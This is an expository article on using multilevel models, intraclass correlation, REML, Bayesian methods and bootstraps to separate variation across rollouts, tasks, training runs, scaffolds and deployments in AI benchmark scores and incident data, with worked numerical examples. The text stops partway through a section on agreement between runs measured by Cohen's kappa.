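# Variation between training runs, models and deployments in AI capability and incident data

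## What varies, and at which level

An AI model that solves a programming task on one attempt may fail it on the next. A second model from the same training recipe may be better or worse than the first, and a system that works well in one hospital may do poorly in another. People who test AI systems and agencies that collect accident reports have data from particular attempts, systems and places, but want to draw conclusions about others. The standard tool for this is the multilevel model, which includes a separate variance for each source of variation. Researchers have long used a related method, generalizability theory, to analyze exam scores and ratings, and some now apply it to AI.

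A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking them. A single benchmark score does not show how much of the result comes from luck in the attempts, the choice of tasks, the training run, the software around the model or the place of use. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system scores 68%. "Running it again" could mean repeating the attempts, which might give 67%, using new tasks of the same kind, which might give 63%, or training a fresh copy of the model, which might give 72%.

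### The ladder of levels

Variation can arise at several levels, from a single attempt up to the setting in which people use the system.

| Level | What differs from one case to the next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Chance within one attempt by a finished system at one task | An assistant books the right flight on its first try and the wrong one on its second, from the same request |
| Task | The problems in the test | An evaluator replaces this year's contest problems with last year's |
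| Training run | The random seed, which sets the starting weights, the order of the data and other random choices in training | A developer runs one training script twice and gets two models with different scores |
| Model | The recipe: data, size, training method | A firm swaps one company's model for another's |
| Scaffold | The software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and turns its outputs into actions | The same model works with and without a tool for running its own code |
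| Deployment | The users, tools, operator and rules of one setting | A bank and a phone company use the same support assistant |

To see what one level contributes, a researcher varies it and holds the others fixed. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small agents to find a red ball in a grid world, saved their weights, and then ran each saved agent three more times on the same maps with new random numbers for choosing actions. Because the weights and maps were the same, differences among an agent's replays can only come from the rollouts. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) studied the training-run level by training the language model BERT 25 times with new starting weights and a new order of training examples. A training run can itself contain two levels, and they kept the seed for the first, general stage of training separate from the seed for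 later fine-tuning on a specific task.

Repeated runs show only the variation caused by what changes between them, so a small spread can be falsely reassuring. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, reports three runs of one model with different seeds and warns against using the spread to judge whether two models differ. All three runs used the same questions, so they could not show how the score would change with other questions, which the paper describes as the larger uncertainty.

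The effect of one level can also depend on another, which statisticians call an interaction. Some maps may be easy for one training run and hard for others, and a scaffold may help one model but hamper another. Interactions matter because they can change which system ranks first. A task that is equally hard for every system doesn't affect the ranking.

The boundaries between levels are partly conventional. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats one language model at high and at minimal reasoning effort as two different models. An analyst who pooled the two settings would count the same variation as variation within one model.

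### Scores and incidents

Data about AI systems come in two broad kinds, capability data and incident data, and the ladder is much easier to apply to capability data. Capability data are scores on tasks that an evaluator chose. The evaluator knows how many attempts the system made, has the successes as well as the failures, and usually knows which model and scaffold produced them. Incident data are records of harmful or worrying events that came to light during use. Nobody chose these events, and often nobody outside the company knows how much the system was used.

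According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), the AIAAIC repository, one of three that researchers commonly cite, defines an incident as an event that "becomes public". The other two, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, take their incidents from news articles. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says such entries lack activity logs, details of the system and information about its tools. Without these, a reader often cannot tell at which level an incident arose, because the same bad outcome could come from one unlucky rollout, a poor scaffold or an operator's lax rules. Relying on news coverage also skews the sample, since it misses unreported incidents and, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), gives too much weight to large, English-speaking companies and other AI actors.

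Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of exposure as the denominator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. In practice, analysts measure it as an amount of use, such as miles driven, hours of work or conversations held. If one operator of driverless cars has 12 crashes in a million miles and another has 20 in four million, the second has more crashes but a lower crash rate, 5 per million miles against 12. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes this rate with the amount of use and with people's readiness to notice and report. For most kinds of AI harm, the denominator is missing because usage data do not exist or companies do not publish them.

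Even compulsory reporting does not necessarily make incident counts comparable. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance, but not how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The published counts are therefore not adjusted for exposure. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may also report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more, and a single crash can generate several reports. The reporting threshold is lower for automated driving than for driver assistance, so the automated driving count includes more of the minor crashes.

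The line between capability data and incident data is blurry. A company that logs every session of its product can count both failures and total use, which makes its incident data much more like a test result, but outsiders rarely see such logs.

### Spread, and the error of an average

Suppose a developer trains the same system five times and the five models score 62, 66, 68, 70 and 74%. The mean is 68%. Variance measures how widely values scatter around their mean. These scores are 6, 2, 0, 2 and 6 points from the mean, and the squares of those distances add up to 80. Dividing by four (one less than the number of runs, the usual correction for a sample) gives a variance of 20. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 4.5 points, and is in the same units as the scores.

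The standard error estimates how far the average of these five runs is likely to be from the average of very many runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here gives 2 points. With twenty runs, the standard error would fall to 1 point, but the standard deviation would stay near 4.5 because adding runs does not make them more alike. A developer comparing two training recipes needs the standard error, while someone who will receive one model from one run needs the standard deviation. If a paper reports "68 ± 2" without naming the measure, readers cannot tell whether the 2 describes the spread between runs or the uncertainty in their average.

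Both quantities also depend on what counts as one observation. Counting observations that depend on one another as if they were independent is an error statisticians call pseudo-replication. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students, gives the example of a simulation of a million data packets from a single run, whose author claims a million observations and a tiny standard error. The packets shared one network layout, one seed and one set of conditions, so Krishnamachari calls them "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

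In AI evaluation, it is easy to mistake many attempts by one trained model for evidence about variation between training runs. If a model attempts 1,000 different tasks and succeeds at 680, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 65% to 71%. That interval is valid for this model on tasks of this kind. Ten thousand attempts would reduce the standard error to about half a point, but they would still come from one training run, so they could not show how much a second run's success rate would differ. Estimating that difference requires training the model again. In the invented example above, two of the five runs fall outside the interval, at 62% and 74%.

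*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) shows the same problem one level down, among tasks. Lamberti tested whether the format of a reviewer's comments helps AI models edit code. He used 36 tasks, seven models and two formats, and repeated every combination 13 times, for a total of 6,552 runs. His first analysis treated the runs as independent observations. He later replaced it with one that averages the repeats and takes a single difference between formats for each task, which leaves 36 observations per model. Additional repeats would make the estimate for each task slightly more precise but would not increase the number of tasks.

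The simplest remedy is to average the data up to the level at which observations are independent, as Lamberti did. Krishnamachari recommends that students start with this. The alternative is to fit a multilevel model with a separate variance for each level.

### Nested and crossed, fixed and random

Whether an analyst can separate the effects of two levels depends on how the data combine them. In a crossed design, every member of one level is paired with every member of the other. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models through all four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, using the same 15 retail tasks and the same simulated customer. If a model's score differs between scaffolds, the model, the tasks and the customer cannot be the cause, but with so few tasks the difference could still be due to chance.

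In a nested design each member of the lower level belongs to only one member of the upper. Tasks usually sit inside one benchmark this way, and patients inside one hospital. Nesting does no harm when it reflects how the world works, but it can tie together two things that someone wants to tell apart. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), two of the models ran on local machines and a third only through its maker's hosted service. A gap between the third model and the others could come from the model or from the service, and that design alone cannot say which. (The researchers wanted to check that their findings were not quirks of one set-up, a purpose for which the variety was useful.)

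Hardy and colleagues describe public leaderboards for AI agents as partially crossed: some models appear with several scaffolds, others with one, and many combinations are missing. Models and scaffolds that appear on several benchmarks link the data across them. If two parts of a leaderboard share no models, scaffolds or benchmarks, a statistical model can still estimate the difference between them, but the estimate then comes from its statistical assumptions. Sources of variation are often harder to separate in incident records, because operators tend to differ in system, users and rules all at once.

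An analyst uses fixed effects to study the specific groups in the data, such as four scaffolds or three hospitals. With random effects, the analyst treats the groups as draws from a larger population and estimates how much its members differ. A random-effects model also uses data from the other groups when estimating a group with little data, which pulls that group's estimate toward the overall mean (shrinkage).

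An analysis can treat the same tasks as either fixed or random. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance across all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error, as NIST's *New Report* notes in its summary of the work, because it has to account for the chance involved in which questions are in the test. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

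Treating groups as draws from one population assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular group to differ from the others. Five training runs that differ only in their random seed meet this assumption about as well as any groups can. Scaffolds may not meet it. One of the two scaffolds in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* was used in training one of the models, so there was reason to expect that pair to do well before seeing any scores. A children's clinic among general hospitals raises the same problem. Analysts usually add the known difference to the model as a predictor and assume exchangeability only for the variation that remains.

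### To what is the conclusion meant to apply?

All these choices depend on which new runs, models or deployments the conclusion is meant to apply to. Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact, which is one particular trained model, from the procedure that made it. A company that will ship only that model can ignore the variation between training runs, because its customers will never use a model from another run. A researcher who claims that a new training method works better must account for that variation, because a single run is only one observation of the method, however many tasks the resulting model is tested on.

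Whether the fit between model and scaffold counts as signal or error also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Hardy and colleagues count it as signal for a buyer of a complete product, who is paying partly for a good fit, and as error when the aim is to rank the models themselves. The same scores can therefore be reliable for the buyer and unreliable for the ranking. The purpose also determines the unit of analysis. Lamberti counted tasks in order to draw conclusions about tasks. Reveron-Fonseca wanted conclusions about kinds of agent, so he counted training runs, and he states explicitly that maps are not replicates.

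Few papers say plainly what their population is. Lamberti defines his as the tasks that his templates can generate, which are model-building scripts in R, in six size ranges, with particular kinds of planted flaw. This population is narrow and clearly leaves out most programming. Larger claims need populations that are harder to define. Hardy and colleagues treat the scaffolds on a leaderboard as draws from contemporary scaffolds in general, but the leaderboard contains only those that people built and submitted, which are not a random sample. Whether next year's scaffolds will resemble them is a judgement that more data from the same leaderboard will not settle. Hardy and colleagues also warn that a result which carries over to new tasks of the same kind does not show that the benchmark represents real use.

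## How a multilevel model divides the variation

A multilevel model writes each score as a sum of parts, one for each source of variation. With two levels, such as training runs and the tests made on each run, the equation is

yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

In this equation, yᵢⱼ is the i-th score from run j, and μ is the mean over all the runs that the recipe could produce. The group effect uⱼ is the difference between run j's true score and that mean, and the error eᵢⱼ covers everything else that affected the score. If μ is 68%, run 3's true score is 2 points above μ, and one test of run 3 comes out 1 point low, the recorded score is 68 + 2 − 1 = 69%.

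An analyst sees only the score of 69. To recover its parts, the analyst assumes that the group effects come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and the errors from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². With five runs, the analyst then estimates one between-group variance, τ², instead of five unrelated effects. If group effects and errors are independent, the variance of a single score is τ² + σ².

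### What repeated scores from one group are worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of that total which lies between groups:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

It is also the correlation between two scores from the same run. At ρ = 0, two scores from one run are no more alike than scores from different runs. At ρ = 1, a second score from the same run adds nothing. (Studies of benchmark rankings build their reliability coefficients from the same kind of ratio.)

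Scores that share a group effect partly repeat each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent scores. If each run supplies m scores, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent scores. This factor is called the design effect. Suppose five runs attempt 100 tasks each, with different tasks for each run, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 500 outcomes carry about as much information as 500 / 5.95 = 84 independent ones. With 1,000 tasks per run, the equivalent number would rise only to 98. It could never pass 100, because each run contributes the equivalent of at most 1/ρ = 20 independent outcomes. Adding a sixth run of 100 tasks to the original five would contribute the equivalent of about 17 more.

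Real values of ρ can be much higher. In Lamberti's experiment on code review comments, the 13 repeats of a task were so similar that ρ reached 0.95 for one model's correctness, a design effect of 12.4. For the length of Claude Sonnet's answers, ρ was 0.78, so 468 paired comparisons were worth about 45 independent ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in the notes that an AI agent keeps for itself, reports a ρ of 0.69 for five models that shared a random seed. Its 45 runs therefore carried as much information as 12 independent runs. The seed also determined the topic and the false fact planted in the notes, so models with the same seed faced the same problem.

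With three levels, each variance has its own divisor. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives the formula for an agent trained from S seeds, each tested in K environments with N attempts per environment:

variance of the mean = σ²(seed) / S + σ²(environment) / (SK) + σ²(attempt) / (SKN)

In an invented example with 5 seeds, 20 environments per seed and 50 attempts per environment, the variances are 4 squared points between seeds, 100 between environments and 2,000 between attempts. Dividing each by the total number of seeds, environments or attempts gives 0.8, 1.0 and 0.4, and the standard error is the square root of their sum, about 1.5 points. An analyst who treats all 5,000 attempts as independent divides the total variance, 2,104, by 5,000 and takes the square root, which gives 0.65 points. Seeds contribute almost nothing to that figure, although they account for more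 than a third of the true variance of the mean.

### Pass or fail

Many AI evaluations record only whether an attempt succeeded. A normal distribution is unbounded, so applying it to success rates can give impossible values, below 0 or above 1. *Sparse Binary Reward Degrades Agent Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Seed Evaluation* reports a 95% interval of −0.13 to 0.65 for the success rate of an agent trained by reinforcement learning from several seeds.

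The logistic form avoids this by adding up the effects on the scale of log-odds, which has no limits, and then converting the sum to a probability:

logit(pⱼ) = log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = μ + uⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability that each attempt in run j passes. The equation has no separate error term because pⱼ also determines the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, which is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

Effects in log-odds are awkward to read. If the typical run succeeds 68% of the time and τ is 0.5, a run one standard deviation above the middle succeeds 78% of the time, and a run one standard deviation below it 56%. If the typical run succeeds 95% of the time, the same τ gives 97% and 92%. The value of ρ also depends on the scale. Analysts working in log-odds usually put the variance of a single outcome at π²/3, or 3.29, so when τ is 0.5, ρ is 0.25 / (0.25 + 3.29) = 0.07. Calculated from the raw passes and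 fails around a 68% success rate, ρ is closer to 0.05.

Logistic models keep every interval between 0 and 100%, but the intervals can still be wide. In the reinforcement-learning example, one seed reached a success rate of 36% and another produced badly degenerate output, so any interval that accurately reflects the variation between seeds would be wide.

### When every run faces the same tasks

In most evaluations all the runs attempt the same items, so runs and items are crossed. The equation then needs more terms:

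yᵢⱼᵣ = μ + uⱼ + vᵢ + wᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ

The new index r numbers the repeated attempts by one run at one item.

| Term | What it stands for | Does it change the gap between two runs? |
|---|---|---|
| uⱼ | Run j is better or worse in general | Yes |
| vᵢ | Item i is easier or harder for every run | No |
| wᵢⱼ | Item i suits run j better or worse than its general level predicts | Yes |
| eᵢⱼᵣ | Luck in one rollout | Yes |

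For pass/fail data, the first four terms on the right go inside the logit and the last one drops out, as before.

Analysts can add a term for any other source of variation they recorded. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), on what language models can report about their own computation, uses terms for the domain, the object, the item and the seed. Dividing each source's variance by the total gives its intraclass correlation. Analysts can then check whether domains and objects account for more of the variation than seeds do, since a pattern smaller than the variation between seeds would be hard to take seriously.

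*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists three assumptions behind adding variances in this way: that repeats and prompt variants are exchangeable, that effects are additive except for interactions between pairs of factors, and that the random effects are independent with mean zero. For prompt variants, exchangeability means that they all measure the same thing, so the wording may change but the task, answer format and scoring stay the same. Averaging over more items, prompts and repeats reduces the random parts of the error, but not the effect of a choice that the whole study shares, such as a single scoring method. That effect appears only when someone repeats the study with a different choice.

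### Why one attempt per cell is not enough

A cell is one combination of levels, such as run 2 on item 7. If each run attempts each item once, wᵢⱼ and eᵢⱼᵣ always appear together, so we can estimate only the sum of their variances. If run 2 fails item 7 and all the other runs pass it, the failure may be due to a lasting weakness on that item or to chance, and only further attempts by run 2 at item 7 can distinguish the two.

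*Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much small changes to a prompt affect accuracy, used one inference run for each combination of item and prompt change. Its estimate of prompt sensitivity therefore includes any variation that would occur between runs of the same prompt.

The same problem arises at the level of training runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models with different combinations of ingredients switched on or off. With one seed per combination, there were as many coefficients as observations, so no data were left to estimate the noise. The researchers first used Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and estimates the noise from their spread. This gave a standard error of 0.0102 nats (a unit of prediction loss) for each effect. Repeated runs later gave a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats for a single run, which implies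 a standard error of about 0.0018 for an effect measured with one seed. Lenth's method had overstated the noise more than fivefold, presumably because more of the ingredients mattered than it assumes.

### Five runs, worked through

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a system five times, tests each run once on 500 items, and gets scores of 62, 65, 61, 68 and 64%.

The mean is 64%, and the squared distances from it add up to 30, so the observed variance is 30 / 4 = 7.5 squared points. Some of this variance would occur even if all five runs were equally good. A system with a true success rate of 64%, tested on 500 items drawn independently, has a sampling variance of 0.64 × 0.36 / 500, which is 4.6 squared points. Subtracting this from 7.5 leaves 2.9 for τ², so the standard deviation between runs is about 1.7 points, though five runs give only a rough estimate.

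A tiny ρ can matter when each run has many items. With the same numbers, the variance of a single pass or fail is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.23, or about 2,300 squared points, so ρ is only about 0.0013. But with 500 items per run, the design effect is 1.6, so 2,500 outcomes carry about as much information as 1,540 independent ones.

This calculation treats each run as if it had its own sample of items. If all five runs used the same 500 items, it subtracts too much. For example, if every run solved the same 320 items and failed the same 180, all five scores would be 64%, yet the binomial formula would still predict a variance of 4.6 squared points. The formula includes variation from drawing easier or harder items, but shared items raise or lower all the scores together.

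*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the total variance for a single model into data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the model's own sampling. With several runs, scores differ because of the run effect and the run-by-item variation, which combines the interaction wᵢⱼ and the rollout noise eᵢⱼᵣ. If the run-by-item variation is half the binomial value, the developer should subtract 2.3 squared points instead of 4.6. That leaves 5.2 squared points, or a standard deviation between runs of about 2.3 points.

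The developer can estimate the half from the table of 5 runs by 500 items instead of guessing. The scatter that remains after subtracting each run's average and each item's average from the outcomes estimates the run-by-item variation. If the question is how the runs differ on these 500 items only, run-by-item variation is part of the real difference, and the developer should subtract only rollout noise, which requires repeated attempts to estimate.

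Item difficulty can account for a large part of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a language model before and after fine-tuning on 104 banking support tasks. The success rates were 47.9% and 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. The 14.5-point gap had a standard error of 1.2 points because both versions attempted the same tasks. If the two scores had been independent, its standard error would have been about 4.5 points.

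Their simulated example shows the opposite mistake of ignoring the choice of tasks when the conclusion is about new tasks. They generated 20 tasks with success rates anywhere between 0 and 100% and 20 attempts at each. The average was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points when they kept the tasks separate and 2.5 points when they pooled all 400 attempts. With more attempts per task, the pooled standard error kept falling, while the correct one stayed high.

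### Three ways to estimate the variances

The subtraction in the five-run example is estimation by moments, in which the analyst writes the expected value of each observed variance in terms of the unknown components and solves the equations. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) applied this method to an automated system's decisions on 1,000 complaints. The design crossed the complaints with 36 personas, two models that rewrote the text and six orders of the answer options, with one score for each combination. Differences between the rewriting models, including how they affected particular complaints, accounted for 47% of the variance within complaints. The main effect of persona accounted for 0.04%. Two rewriting models are too few to estimate a variance precisely, but the gap between 47% and 0.04% is large.

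Moment estimates of a variance can be negative, even though a true variance cannot. If the five runs had scored closer together, with an observed variance of 4.0, subtracting 4.6 would have given −0.6. The usual practice is to record zero, as *Same Facts, Different Remedy* did for its one negative estimate, which was tiny. A zero recorded this way means that the groups differed no more than expected by chance, which does not show that they are identical.

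Maximum likelihood instead finds the values of μ, τ² and σ² that make the observed data most probable. Plain maximum likelihood underestimates the variance between groups because it treats the estimated mean as the true one. In the five-run example, it divides the sum of squared deviations, 30, by five instead of four, which gives an observed variance of 6.0 and leaves only 1.4 for τ². Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) accounts for the mean being estimated and gives 2.9. On balanced data like these, REML agrees with the method of moments whenever the moment estimate is positive. REML is more useful when groups differ in size or cells are missing, because the simple subtraction no longer works.

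Bayesian estimation starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for each unknown parameter, and updates it using the data. Most multilevel models have no formula for the result, so software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw thousands of plausible parameter values. The spread of these values measures the uncertainty, so an analyst can use them to calculate an interval for τ, whereas the moment method gives a single number.

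Someone has to choose the model's priors, and they can decide the outcome. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) simulated two models on three tasks. Model B was better by 2.5 points on a task with 200 questions and equal on two much larger ones. The bootstrap, a resampling method, gave a 95% interval for A minus B of −5.9 to +1.0 points on the average score, which includes zero. The paper's Bayesian model gave −2.1 to −0.3 and so detected the real difference. However, it did so because its priors, which counted as much as 4,000 imaginary answers per task, already correctly put model B 2.5 points ahead.

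### HiBayES

The most developed Bayesian approach to AI evaluation comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe a method and software package for fitting multilevel models to evaluation results. They run four independent chains of draws, discard the first 2,000 draws from each and keep the next 2,000 to 4,000. They check that the chains agree before using the result.

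Their first case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, which scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the items gives about 78%, because there are about five times as many reasoning items. The multilevel model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, as does averaging the two scores. The multilevel model also gives an interval that spans both domains, although results from two domains are weak evidence of performance in a third.

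Their argument against conventional tests is weaker here than it looks. They use a paired t-test, which needs two lists of equal length, and fault it because the analyst must pad the shorter list or discard data. But the coding and reasoning items are different, so they don't form pairs, and an unpaired test doesn't need lists of equal length. In the second case, which compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, they do use unpaired tests. Both approaches then show that GPT-4o did better on the same two benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's plain-language summary, *HiBayES*, also calls the differences similar.

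Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative, but their prior for the standard deviation between domains puts about 95% probability on values below 0.2 in log-odds. The coding and reasoning scores turned out to be about 1.8 apart. The 8,000 responses were enough data to override the prior, which might not have happened with a few dozen.

The rule they propose for declaring two models equivalent is riskier. Two models count as equivalent when the narrower of their intervals lies inside the wider. A model tested on ten items has an interval wide enough to contain those of many very different models, so two models can satisfy the rule only because there is too little data to distinguish them. Longjohn and colleagues advise comparing models by an interval for the difference between them, which avoids this problem.

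The third case best supports the method. The institute's researchers ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 practical tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task and different levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time. A statistical model that assigns similar success rates to similar tasks fits such data badly. The researchers therefore used a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success probability for each combination of system, settings and task from a distribution that can concentrate near 0 and 1. It predicted the data better than the ordinary binomial model. Its results also indicated that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and helped o1 on all but the hard tasks.

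### When a logistic model cannot be fitted

Lamberti found a more extreme version of the same pattern. Each of his cells contained one model's 13 attempts at one task with one comment format. In 81.9% of the cells, the attempts were either all correct or all incorrect, and he concluded that he could not fit a logistic multilevel model.

The obstacle is called separation, and it arises when, for example, a model passes a task 13 times out of 13. The probability of that result is 0.51 if the success rate is 95%, 0.88 if it is 99% and 0.99 if it is 99.9%. The likelihood keeps rising as the rate approaches 100%, where the log-odds are infinite, so no finite estimate of them is best. Treating tasks as random effects usually keeps the estimates from becoming too extreme, because extreme effects are improbable under a normal distribution. But when most cells are extreme, the estimated variance can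 grow so large that the distribution barely constrains the effects, and the fit becomes unstable.

Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when all attempts succeed or all fail, even though the true success rate need not be 100% or 0%. For example, 13 passes out of 13 are still compatible with a true success rate of about 80%.

Lamberti replaced the logistic model with a linear one, fitted by REML, that models the probability of success in percentage points and always gives finite estimates. Its errors are not normal, because an outcome can only be 0 or 1, so he treats its p-values as rough checks. Of the 89 linear fits, which include those for answer length, 42 also had problems, with a variance estimated at zero or a correlation at plus or minus one. A Bayesian analyst would handle separation with a prior that makes near-infinite effects improbable,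 but the estimates for tasks with perfect records would then depend heavily on that prior.

### The case for simpler methods

Analysts who only need a reliable error bar for an average have two well-tested alternatives that require neither priors nor a distribution for the group effects. One is clustered standard errors, which sum the deviations from the ordinary average within each group before squaring them, and so account for correlation between scores in the same group. In the five-run example, clustering by run gives a standard error of 1.2 points for the mean, whereas treating all 2,500 outcomes as independent gives 0.96.

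The bootstrap imitates repeating the study by drawing a new sample from the data with replacement and recalculating the result. It does this thousands of times and takes the range of the results as the interval, which depends on which units the bootstrap draws. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions for texts written by many people. The cluster bootstrap draws people and keeps all their texts, while the hierarchical bootstrap draws people and then draws again among each person's texts, which gives more conservative intervals. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical version for agents that operate computer programs. This version draws scenarios, then variations in the set-up, then rollouts, because drawing rollouts alone greatly understates the uncertainty.

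Resampling can also divide the variation between sources. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) combines multiple training seeds with bootstrap samples of each test set, using tests in several languages. This makes it possible to estimate separately how much the seeds and the choice of test examples contribute. The bootstrap samples take little compute, but each seed requires another training run.

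Simpler methods often lead to the same conclusion as a multilevel model. Lamberti tested his task-level differences by randomly flipping their signs, and his multilevel models reached the same decision in 80 of 89 comparisons, including all 26 in the main experiment. *HSPR* (2026) estimates a coding agent's benchmark score from a limited number of tasks. Removing the hierarchical part of its method raised the average error only from 1.66 to 1.81 percentage points, and the interval for that increase just included zero. Choosing tasks at random instead of adaptively raised the error to 3.09 points.

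The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that compares naive intervals, a bootstrap over items, a cluster bootstrap and Bayesian multilevel models from the HiBayES package. The first two methods ignore groups, so they gave biased estimates and could show false differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounts for groups, but its estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. On an agentic benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

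That stability is useful to an evaluator who can run only a few attempts per task, but a strong prior keeps an estimate stable whether or not it is accurate. Real benchmarks have no known true value to check the estimate against, so simulations with known effects, using both right and wrong priors, would be a fairer test. The cluster bootstrap is also weak when data are scarce, because with five runs it can only resample those five.

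The choice also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Clustered standard errors measure the uncertainty in the average, but they don't estimate τ², the variance between runs. A developer who wants to know how far the next training run is likely to fall from the average needs that estimate, which can come from the subtraction in the five-run example or from a full multilevel model.

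## How much repeated training runs differ on ordinary benchmarks

Researchers measure how much training runs differ by changing only the random seed and scoring every resulting model on the same items. Changing the starting weights and the data order together gives the total variation between runs, while changing one at a time shows how much variation each can produce alone.

Variation between training runs is easily confused with variation between checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through a run. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) studied whether a short warm-up on artificial data, such as strings of nested brackets, improves language models. They tested each model every 1,000 steps and averaged the results from step 5,000 to step 10,000. They called an improvement stable if its mean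 exceeded its standard deviation across those checkpoints. For a model with 3 billion parameters (weights), trained on one of their data mixtures, the warm-up added 3.5 points on a common-sense test, with a standard deviation of 0.2. But all six checkpoints came from one pair of runs, so the small standard deviation is weak evidence that the gain would recur with another seed. They repeated only one such comparison with three seeds.

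Testers can remove the variation between rollouts by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). They can also reduce it by averaging several attempts at each item.

### Ten seeds at five sizes

In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the pre-training of Pythia, a family of open language models trained on a 300-billion-token collection of English documents. Pre-training is the first and most general stage of training a language model. Pythia had one run per size, and they added nine more at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for a total of fifty including the originals. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints.

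The seed changed both the starting weights and the contents of the training batches, so these runs cannot show which mattered more. Each seed produced different sequences, not just a different order, because the software shuffled the documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length.

The models were tested on eight benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. On four of these, models of every size did no better than guessing, so only the other four are useful for comparing runs. Those four cover science questions, everyday physical reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage. On them, models of the same size had similar accuracy across random seeds, except for two runs at 410 million parameters.

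Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two runs give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kappa between runs peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. The researchers suspect that all the models began by choosing the same wrong default answer, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge. Agreement between each run's earlier checkpoints and its own last one kept rising until training ended, which shows that each run settled on its answers, though these differed between runs.

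Runs counted as outliers if their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. This is a weak test by itself, because ten normally distributed scores will include such a value roughly one time in five. But the only outliers were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, which were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in prediction error during training).

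The researchers used a statistical model of the weights to sort checkpoints into five states. These two runs left the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell. This is of limited use as an early warning, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably. Their fit at this size (R² of 0.99) is also based on ten runs, two of them extreme.

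### How scores can match while answers differ

Two runs can get the same score while differing on which questions they answer correctly. Suppose each run answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 480 questions, only one is right on 240 (120 for each run), and both are wrong on the remaining 280. They choose the same wrong option on 145 of those 280, so they give the same answer to 625 questions in total. If chance agreement is 25%, kappa is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5.

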